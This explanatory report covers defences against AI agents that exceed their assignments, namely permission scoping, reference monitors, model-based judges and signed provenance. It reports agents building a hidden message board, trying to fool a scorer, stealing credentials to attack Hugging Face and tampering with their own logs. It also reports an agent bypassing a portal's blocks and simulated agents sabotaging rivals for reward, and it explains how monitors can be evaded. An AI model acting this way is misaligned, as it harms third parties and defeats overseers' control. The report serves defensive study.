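# Cross-agent monitoring and authenticated state provenance as defences against unauthorized actions by AI agents

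## Permissions, assignments and shared state

Cross-agent monitoring and authenticated state provenance are two proposed safeguards for systems in which several AI agents work on the same resources. Cross-agent monitoring means using another agent, or a monitor that sees several agents at once, to check an agent's actions or messages. Authenticated state provenance is a cryptographically protected record of who produced each piece of shared data, when, and from which inputs. Both are meant for a common arrangement in which agents can do far more on a shared system than anyone has asked of them, and each acts on information that others have written. The evidence for both safeguards is still early.

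### Agents and the state they share

A large language model (LLM) only produces text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an AI agent as an LLM combined with tools, credentials and an objective, which chooses actions to pursue that objective. A tool is any function that other software exposes to the model, such as a database query, an outgoing email or a command on a server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools are used. The surrounding software shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and its arguments. The software, not the model, executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. The tool call is the natural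 place for a check because it is where text turns into an effect on the world.

A multi-agent system contains two or more such agents. Some agents divide up a single job. In an example from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an assistant that has to book a meeting, summarize a financial report and email the highlights uses a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent. Other agents have separate jobs and share only infrastructure, as when several coding agents use one build system. Both kinds depend on shared state, which is anything one agent writes and another reads before acting, such as files, tickets, messages, stored memory and queue entries.

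In security engineering, a principal is a person, service or agent that holds credentials and on whose authority an action takes place. One tool call can have several principals, such as the user who requested the work, the company that deployed the agent, and an agent that delegated part of the job.

### Two incidents and one escalation slot

The simulated security team in Kanchi's *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) is a useful running example. Two agents, A and B, work in a shared queue of security incidents. Each owns one incident and has to resolve it before a deadline. Both are incident coordinators, a role that lets them edit any incident in the queue. Resolving an incident requires the only escalation slot, comparable to a single senior engineer on call, and the queue software gives it to the incident with the higher severity. The schedule allows both incidents to be resolved on time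 if the agents respect the priorities, so a missed deadline is avoidable harm.

Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5, and the facts warrant a 2 for A's incident and a 3 for B's. B should get the slot, but A can take it by editing B's incident to lower the 3 to a 1, or by overstating its own incident as a 4. Either way, B has to wait and may miss its deadline.

The two actions do the same damage, but they stand differently towards A's assignment. Let P be the set of actions that the platform will not block when A attempts them. These are A's technical permissions. Let D be the set of actions and resources that somebody has actually assigned to A for this task, its delegated scope. D is usually a subset of P. A crossing is an action *a* that changes state and for which

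*a* ∈ P \ D,

that is, the platform permits it and the assignment does not cover it. The authorization boundary is the line between what an agent has authorization to do and what it has not, whether or not any software enforces that line.

| Action by agent A | In P | In D | Changes state | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its own incident to the warranted 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Raises its own incident to 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
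| Lowers B's incident from 3 to 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Opens B's incident and only reads it | yes | no | no | no |
| Exploits a software flaw to rewrite the queue's access rules | no | no | yes | no; A has broken an access control |

In Kanchi, a written assignment record determines ownership, which is never inferred from resource names or an agent's apparent intent. A short program can therefore check the log afterwards and determine whether each action was a crossing.

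The row on overstated severity is awkward because the assignment record permits the action, although nobody on the team would say that A was allowed to lie about its incident. A's job includes setting the severity of its own incident, and the record lists resources and actions but not whether the value A enters is true.

### Why permissions run wider than assignments

Administrators grant permissions by role, and roles change slowly, while assignments change by the hour. Kanchi points out that an account on a software build platform can typically cancel any job in a project, even when a given ticket covers only one pipeline, and that no organization reissues its access policies for every ticket. Human teams have the same gap between permissions and assignments, and they close it by convention. If an engineer with access to production systems restarts another team's service without being asked,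 change managers call it an unauthorized change, even though nothing blocked it.

Measurements of ordinary computer systems suggest that the gap between the permissions granted and those needed is large. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had more permissions than they needed. These figures describe software accounts in general rather than LLM agents, but agents use the same access systems.

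One could reply that the permissions are at fault. Under the long-standing principle of least privilege in computer security, each program should have only the privileges its job requires. If P shrank to D, no crossing could occur. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers scope an agent's permissions to its current task and not to a persistent identity.

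Limiting an agent's credentials to its task is a strong defence when someone knows which permissions the task requires. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, recorded the agents' subsequent requests, and submitted the same requests under broad credentials and under credentials limited to the task. The agents, which ran on five small models, chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The service executed 1,649 of them under the broad credentials and none under the limited ones. However, the experiment supplied the correct scope for every task in advance.

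Working out that scope is the hard part. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another, so a fixed list of permitted actions won't work. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user asks for a summary of the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but an older, broad access token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A narrow token would allow the summary but not the user's next request, which is to repair a broken build.

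Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a classifier to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needed. In a test on a synthetic company and tasks, limits by department removed 27.9% of permissions, weighted by risk, compared with granting everything. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions removed by mistake. 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, while Noyan had set 10% as the most a company could tolerate. Each such loss leads to a false block, in which a defence refuses a legitimate action. A stricter or looser setting may not fix these errors, since *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions a task needed and granted ones it did not.

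Asking the user is another way to settle the scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of the task and opens a dialog whenever a call falls outside them. According to Hagverdiyev, PAuth let all 100 test tasks through without interruption when they were worded precisely, but only 71 in their original wording. All 634 hostile calls set off a dialog. A dialog stops a hostile call only if the user rejects it, however, and according to one vendor's figures, again cited by Parkinson and colleagues, users of a coding agent approve 93% of its prompts. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but users who approve out of habit can easily approve a harmful one too.

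Kanchi goes further, arguing from how organizations work, without measurements, that least privilege at the level of single tasks is not achievable at scale. The evidence supports the weaker claim that narrower permissions prevent a good deal of harm but also block a good deal of legitimate work when software has to infer the scope. In the incident queue, the scope can be read from the assignment record, which already shows who owns each incident. Even if P matched D exactly, though, A could still overstate the severity of its own incident. Hagverdiyev reports a similar limit with payments, where a scope that allows a payment does not by itself stop an agent from making it twice.

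### Four properties of a severity value

Suppose B's incident, which stood at 3 this morning, now stands at 1. Somebody investigating has four separate things to establish.

Authentication establishes whether a request came from A, B, or an intruder with a stolen password. It fails more often than one might expect because agents often share an account. O'Reilly observes that when three agents use the same service account, their actions look identical in the logs.

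Authorization determines whether a sender is allowed to make a given change. Surapani and colleagues stress that a model's choice to call a tool does not authorize the call, and that another part of the system has to make that decision. If A sent a request to edit B's incident, which only B may edit, authentication succeeded but authorization was missing.

Integrity means that the stored value is still the one its author wrote. If B wrote 3 and somebody changed the stored figure without going through the queue software, integrity has failed, regardless of which account name appears beside it.

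A value's provenance is the record of who produced it, when, and from which inputs. For example, the provenance of a severity rating might show that agent B set it to 3 at 09:40 after reading an alert from a malware scanner. The part of the record that connects the rating to the alert is the rating's lineage.

A's overstated 4 shows that a value can have these properties and still be wrong. A sent it, A is authorized to set that field, nobody has altered it since, and the record correctly names A as its author. Only the lineage can help reveal the error, because a reader who traces it back to the original alert can see that the alert supports a 2.

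### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three standard cryptographic tools protect integrity and, to different degrees, show who wrote something.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share one. If B keeps the digest of its incident record where A cannot write, B can detect any later change to the record by recomputing the digest and comparing the two. If A could write there, it could alter the record and replace the digest too, because hashing requires no secret. In a hash chain, each record in a log contains a digest of the previous record, so changing an early record breaks its link to the next one. A could repair the links by recomputing the digests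 in every later record, but anyone holding a trusted copy of the newest digest could still detect the change.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and a reader with the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. Someone without the key cannot make a valid tag for an altered message. Any agent that can check a tag can also make one, so if A and B share *k*, a valid tag on B's incident proves only that one of them wrote it. If each agent has its own key, shared only with the queue software, the software can distinguish A's messages from B's, but B must trust it to report accurately what A wrote.

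A digital signature removes that dependence by using two keys. B signs its entries with a private key that no one else holds. A, or anyone else with the matching public key, can verify those entries but cannot forge them. This holds as long as B's private key stays secret and readers know which public key is B's. An old signed record still verifies, so last week's "severity 3" would pass for today's unless the signed message includes a time or a counter.

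None of these tools grants authority. In Hagverdiyev's credentials, the signature protects integrity, while separate statements about task and resource limit what the holder may do. A valid signature by A on a change to B's incident proves that A made the change, but not that A was permitted to make it.

### The reference monitor

Enforcing the boundary takes a different kind of component, a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the United States Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them might write malicious programs.

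Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would change it. It must always be invoked, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and testing are complete, or there would be no grounds for believing that it works in all cases. Anderson used these requirements to criticize GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. GCOS III suspended its memory checks during much of its work for users, and treating the whole system as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

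In the incident queue, a reference monitor would be a short program that checks every edit. It looks up the incident's owner in the assignment record, compares that owner with the authenticated sender, and refuses A's edit to B's incident. The text of a ticket cannot change this decision. The monitor no longer protects B's incident, however, if A can reach the database by another route or rewrite the assignment record. Anderson's design also assumes that every user is positively identified and that communications are protected. The monitor does not provide these safeguards itself, but keys and signatures can supply part of them. A monitoring agent, a language model that judges another agent's proposed or completed actions, can weigh context that a lookup ignores. However, it cannot meet Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to test completely, because nobody can yet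 test a large model exhaustively.

### What each defence is meant to catch

Cross-agent monitoring is meant to detect conduct that looks wrong in context. A monitoring agent should notice A editing an incident that belongs to B, and ideally also A claiming a severity that the alert does not support, or a pattern that emerges only from the actions of several agents together. Authenticated state provenance is meant to detect data that is not what it appears to be, such as a severity on B's incident that carries A's signature or none, a record that somebody altered after its author signed it, or a rating whose stated inputs have changed or never existed. Neither defence stops an action by itself. A suspicious verdict or a failed signature check protects B only if some component that A cannot bypass refuses the edit or corrects the severity before the queue assigns the slot.

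## How agents come to cross a boundary

Agents have left their assigned scope in both real and simulated systems. In the most widely covered case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 misused a service they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In several experiments from the same year, researchers tried to isolate what leads an agent to exceed its scope.

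### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

METR, which evaluates AI models, gives an independent account of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in computer security. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which it must use to obtain a secret value, the flag. The agents were instructed not to obtain the flag any other way and warned that doing so would count as a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and intended them to work in isolation. However, they all installed software from the same internal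 package service, Artifactory, which does not keep its users' activity separate.

The benchmark's creators estimate that the intended vulnerability is useless on 30% to 40% of the targets, which makes those tasks impossible. Agents stuck on such a task often looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found that it could create directories in Artifactory's cache, saw that other agents were using the same cache, and posted a request for ideas as a directory name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

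Creating a directory required only the permissions needed to install packages, but no assignment covered posting on the board, so each post crossed a boundary. The attack on Hugging Face went further, because the agents used stolen credentials and broke access controls.

Agents had created such a board before. According to CyberScoop's summary of OpenAI's report, an agent left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking others to upload a file it could not reach. From the next day, agents that found such notes added their own. The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. The new board appeared within two days of the switch. In May or June, OpenAI had begun training the research model that drove the incident. Agents in training were already using such boards by then, so training may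 have reinforced the habit. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of the board's first message, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured through the intended vulnerability. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI had not implemented.

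On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next day the same agent showed that it could extract data from a Hugging Face server, and participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined the attack in all. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

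METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they expected the board's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. For these experiments, recruiters sought out agents with little budget left, so the volunteers often had little to lose.

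One possible explanation is that the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. OpenAI enables features that let agents delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and evaluation samples, and one of its researchers told METR that this training to collaborate might explain what happened. METR did not test this explanation.

The counts in this account are more reliable than the motives it attributes to the agents. METR had to use instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. These analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of them summarized a plainly deceptive change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. Some of the transcripts were also unreliable because agents had tampered with records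 of their own tool calls.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The section on earlier activity in OpenAI's technical report covers both the communication in May and the July outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

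### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a smaller case that involved no message board. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine sought figures from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of the requests, but the agent got around the blocks and obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only on 10 September, from OpenAI, and is investigating why its own systems missed it.

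The agent bypassed a block, so it broke an access control rather than merely using a permission it already had. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the case offline with a simulated portal and a sign-in saved in the browser. Agents on five current models used the saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. None did so in 30 control sessions with the hazard removed. Current models readily take such a route when it is open, but the replication cannot show that the real agent took it.

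### Testing incentives and listed actions separately

In both incidents an agent could not finish its task by the permitted route, but we cannot tell from this alone how much being blocked mattered compared with, say, the presence of an easy alternative. Kanchi varied such factors one at a time in two simulated environments, the queue of security incidents and a software release pipeline (a series of automated jobs that build and test a program before release).

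Two agents built on the same model each own one pipeline and must complete it by round 12. They share a pool of machines, which runs jobs in the order they joined the queue. As in the incident queue, the agents' role lets them act outside their assignments, so either can cancel or restart any pipeline in the project. Cancelling a job in the other agent's pipeline takes that agent's score from 100 to 0, and no action on an agent's own pipeline can do the same damage.

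Agent *i* receives the reward

*R*ᵢ(λ) = (1 − λ)*S*ᵢ + λ(50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ)/2),

where *S*ᵢ is its own score, *S*ⱼ is the other agent's score, and λ sets how far the reward depends on the comparison. At λ = 0 only the agent's own score counts. At λ = 1 only the difference counts. Take an agent that is about to fail with a score of 0 while the other is about to finish with 100. At λ = 1 its reward is 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it wrecks the other pipeline, both scores are 0 and its reward rises to 50. At λ = 0 the sabotage gains it nothing.

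The main experiment varied three factors: whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the list of candidate actions in the agent's prompt included the action on the other agent's pipeline, and whether the prompt stated the consequence of that action. The tool for carrying out the action was always available, and permissions and tasks stayed the same. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each combination on three models: GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives the number of episodes with a crossing. Each row for an unlisted action covers two combinations, with and without the stated consequence, and both had zero crossings.

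| Reward | Action on the other pipeline | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | unlisted | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | listed | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | listed | yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | unlisted | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | listed | no | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | listed | yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

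No model crossed the boundary unless the prompt listed the action. Listing the action was not enough by itself, since no model crossed when the reward was independent and the prompt stated no consequence. Making the reward competitive clearly increased crossings for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 could be due to chance after Kanchi's correction for the number of comparisons. When the reward was already competitive, stating the consequence significantly increased crossings for all three models. The table supports something closer to an interaction, in which the agent needs both to see the action and to have a reason to take it, than Kanchi's conclusion that representation is decisive and incentive is not.

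The agents' written reasoning also supports this. In the pipeline environment, the agent cited the reward formula or its standing against the other agent in 347 of 396 crossings, and wrote out the arithmetic in 196.

The reason listing matters so much is less clear. The models may not have generated sabotage as an option until the prompt listed it. They may also have treated a listed action as approved, even when an assignment record contradicted this. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Kanchi does not claim to have identified how the models select actions.

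Some of the zeros are also weaker evidence of restraint than they appear. GLM-5 returned empty text in 28% to 35% of calls in two of its unlisted combinations, so some of its apparent restraint was a failure to respond. Even without such failures, a zero in 52 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A simulation of optimal play shows that an agent can take the legitimate alternative and finish its own release in time, but the agent that started behind never did so in any of the 1,247 episodes. The task may therefore have been hopeless for these models, as it was for the agents with impossible ExploitGym targets.

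### The second environment and the newer models

Kanchi had earlier tried the same idea in the incident queue, with ten episodes per condition. The queue did not yet guarantee that both incidents could meet their deadlines. The number of episodes with a crossing again rose with listing and with a stated consequence.

| Model | Action absent | Listed | Listed with consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
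| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 1 | at least 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kanchi writes that no model crossed when the action was absent, but the results include one crossing by GLM-5. That single episode is enough to rule out treating the zeros in the larger experiment as a rule without exceptions. In 43 of the 44 crossings in this environment, the agent was waiting for the escalation slot at the time.

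The zeros for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, are weak evidence of restraint because it and Qwen3-Coder returned no text on 92% to 96% of calls. The counts of actions are still valid, but nobody can tell from an empty reply whether the model considered crossing the boundary and decided not to.

Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not cross in any of 100 episodes across both environments. Those episodes include 20 in which the action was absent and older models almost never crossed either. The condition where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 crossed 9 times out of 10 is more informative. Each newer model crossed 0 times out of 10 there, though with ten episodes the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

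These models wrote about the option before rejecting it. In one episode, Sonnet 5.5 called sabotage a "tempting shortcut" but decided against it because it would harm the other participant. The models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their stated refusals, and ownership or scope in only about 28%. These figures come from a keyword search, and Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognized that it was in a test. If the stated reasons are the real ones, such a model might still edit a colleague's incident without authorization when it expects the edit to be harmless or helpful.

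### A shared board with and without a listing

The effect of listing an option also appears in an experiment modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Wang and colleagues placed 70 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish because they lacked their decryption key, which a note in their workspace said had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a message board that nobody had assigned to the agents, and no rule prohibited messaging.

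All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 of them posted a request, the first 62 seconds after the first agent started. In the control run, the same line listed a read-only mirror, a copy of files that agents cannot write to. The board was still running but was not listed, and none of the 70 agents posted. Chance would very rarely produce a difference as large as 11 of 70 agents in one run against 0 of 70 in the control.

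The researchers also tried a rule in the prompt against messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. The rule was therefore not enough to prevent posting under those conditions. Whether it reduced or increased posting is unknown, because these runs differed in other ways from those in which 11 of 35 posted. They had 100 agents instead of 70, and they included an extra sentence about scoring that may have raised the pressure to finish.

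The replication covers only the early part of the incident. No agent passed a key to another, because none of the agents holding keys opened the message board, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the break-in. The replication also made the agents' task easier by providing a message board in the configuration. The agents of July 2026 had to make their own out of a package service that OpenAI had provided.

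### Boundary violations in everyday tasks

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which measures how often agents exceed a user's authorization in tasks based on documented real-world cases. Its sandbox leaves both authorized and unauthorized routes open and records which one the agent takes. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness.

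Agents exceeded their authorization more often under benign pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%), in which someone plants hostile instructions in material the agent reads. Whether the action caused direct harm made little difference, with rates of 17.9% when it did and 20.8% when it did not. This fits poorly with the reasons the newer Claude models gave in Kanchi's experiment. If concern about harm generally restrained agents, one would expect a clearly lower rate for harmful actions.

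Publicly reported incidents also seldom involve an attacker. Wang and colleagues collected reports of agent failures and found 72 eligible incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and taking a high-impact action that nobody had limited or confirmed. Such failures do not always cross a boundary, since an agent can delete the wrong file within its own scope.

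In many of these cases the agent seems not to have noticed the danger. Wang and colleagues had a model review 164 harmful sessions from their replications, and it found none in which the agent named the hazard in its text before acting. In 64 of those sessions, the agent had already received a tool output that showed the hazard. In July 2026, by contrast, agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and joined it.

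Repeating the rule in the user's message reduced the share of sessions with harm from 85–98% to 67–80%. A note after each tool output that named both the hazard and its consequence was more effective. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models did so in at most 62%. In Kanchi's pipeline, stating a consequence had increased crossings. The results presumably differ because the statement in Kanchi's pipeline described an advantage over a competitor, while the note described damage to the user's own work.

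Choosing a better model helps less than Claude Sonnet 5.5's 0 crossings out of 100 in Kanchi's tests might suggest. When Wang and colleagues tested Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it completed, while the other models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same set. Across the five models in their main runs, they attribute 75% of the variation in harm rates to differences between replications and only 2% to differences between models.

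### Which causes the two defences could address

Neither cross-agent monitoring nor authenticated provenance removes the pressures behind these actions. People who design agent systems can remove some of those pressures by not setting impossible tasks, not rewarding agents for a rival's failure, and not listing actions on other agents' resources. However, agents can still find options that nobody listed. Nobody told the agents at OpenAI that a package cache could carry messages, but at least two of them discovered this independently within hours of each other, and everyone who came across the boards they started could then see that it was possible.

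Monitoring can catch the action that results from the pressure. A monitoring agent that knows the assignments can recognize when an agent cancels a job in someone else's pipeline, whatever the motive, and the model-based judge that Kanchi tested in the incident queue refused every crossing. When agents knowingly leave their scope, their written reasoning gives a monitor further evidence, as the sabotage calculations did in the pipeline. An agent that has overlooked a hazard leaves no such evidence, so the monitor has to spot the hazard itself. The message board is also difficult to detect, because one oddly named directory in a cache looks harmless until somebody sees hundreds of agents reading and answering it. In the Medicare case, a monitor on OpenAI's side could have noticed an agent continuing after the portal had refused it.

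Provenance addresses fewer of these causes. It could help where an agent mistakes another agent's request for an assignment from its principal. The agents on the board chose their own names and gave one another work, and a verified record of origin would have shown that the work did not come from OpenAI. But many of them already knew they were dealing with other agents and joined anyway, so the record would have mattered only if some component had refused to carry out work that lacked proper authority. In Kanchi's pipeline, even a perfect record would not remove the cause, because the agent cancels its rival's job openly and under its own name.

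## Using one agent to check another's actions

Software passes a monitoring agent a record of another agent's work, with instructions about what to look for, and the monitoring agent returns a verdict. Whoever builds such a system has to decide what goes into the record, when the check runs, which verdicts are possible, and who must act on an alarm.

### What the monitor receives

The monitoring agent in Kanchi's incident queue, the judge, receives the calling agent's name, the proposed call, and the assignment record. When agent A tries to lower the severity of agent B's incident to 1, the judge can see that the incident belongs to B and can refuse the call without knowing anything about malware or deadlines.

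Most workplaces have no such record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has to infer its assignment from what the user typed. In its auto mode, a classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while the software strips out the agent's explanations and the outputs of its tools. It removes the explanations because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it, and the tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive through them.

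The classifier loses some useful facts this way. If the agent wants to delete job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a listing from one it made up. Anthropic accepted this loss partly because adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

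A monitor may also need to see the agent's earlier actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. Each of its steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops.

Delegation between agents can hide who asked for the work. When Claude Code's main agent hands a task to a subagent, the subagent's monitor receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs one check before the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task. A second check reviews the subagent's full action history when the subagent returns its results, in case something it read while working has redirected it.

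### When the check runs and who acts on an alarm

Checking an action before execution can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. Checking alongside the agent or afterwards avoids the delay, but may detect damage only after it has happened. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a compromise, in which a monitor at the boundary between an agent and the outside world can release, refuse or defer an effect. The monitor has to decide only before the effect becomes irreversible. In the incident queue, A's edit could stay pending until the queue next assigns the escalation slot, because the edit does B no harm before then.

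Claude Code uses a classifier to check some actions before they are executed. File reads and searches skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through a fast first stage, which gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons at length and makes the final decision.

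The agent receives a refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user for input. If no user is present, it ends the process.

If an alarm does not block anything, a person needs the authority and the duty to respond to it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) lists signals that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, including port scans and unauthorized repositories. It argues that the main failure was the lack of a rule requiring an interruption or a deeper review when such signals appeared.

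OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's target for issuing the alert is another 30 minutes, so an hour can pass before they pause the activity, which is a long time given how fast the message board of July 2026 grew.

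### Both defences in the incident queue

A reference monitor looks up who owns the incident and refuses A's edit because the owner is B. The judge receives the same facts as text and has to reach the same conclusion by reading them.

Kanchi tested both defences in a repaired version of the queue, whose schedule has two rounds of slack for each incident. Pairs of agents on GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran 40 episodes each with no defence, with the reference monitor, and with the judge. The table gives the number of episodes in which a crossing took effect and the number in which the other agent missed a deadline it could have met.

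| Model | Outcome | No defence | Reference monitor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | crossing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | missed deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | crossing | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | missed deadline | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | crossing | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | missed deadline | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reference monitor, the number of crossings had to be zero unless the software had a bug. The monitor blocks every call whose target falls outside the caller's assignment, and the program that counts crossings counts only such calls. Kanchi therefore treats the zeros as a check that the software works.

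The judge missed no crossings and made no false blocks under the definition that Kanchi registered before the experiment. These zeros are meaningful because a language model could have misread a call or refused legitimate ones. A stricter definition would count one false block, of a DeepSeek call that named the other agent's incident and would have failed anyway.

The fall in missed deadlines is the more informative result for the reference monitor, because neither design guarantees it. Agents that could no longer cross might have delayed each other in another way, or missed their own deadlines instead. Under the reference monitor, both agents finished in all 40 episodes, whichever model they ran on. Without a defence, both finished in only 16 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 with DeepSeek.

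The reference monitor adds no model calls and no delay. The judge ran about 10 times per episode with DeepSeek, 12 with GLM-5 and 30 with Sonnet 4.5. Each call took a median of 0.82 seconds, which adds roughly 8 to 25 seconds to an episode. The judge cost between $0.16 and $0.48 per 40 episodes, which is small compared with the $242 spent on the agents over the whole evaluation.

When the assignment record is this clear, the judge does the same job as a lookup, but more slowly. It might be useful where no record settles who owns what, or where ownership changes during the work, but Kanchi did not test such cases. The evaluation used only one judge model with one prompt. Agents that know about a monitor may learn to evade it, and the experiment did not measure that risk.

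The figures also have some smaller weaknesses. An expired login and a network outage crashed 50 Sonnet 4.5 episodes in this experiment and the pipeline experiment. The software deleted the partial logs of crashed attempts before retrying, so the counts without a defence may be slightly low. The judge made only about 2,000 decisions, so there could easily have been no false blocks even if the true rate were one per thousand.

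### An overstated severity

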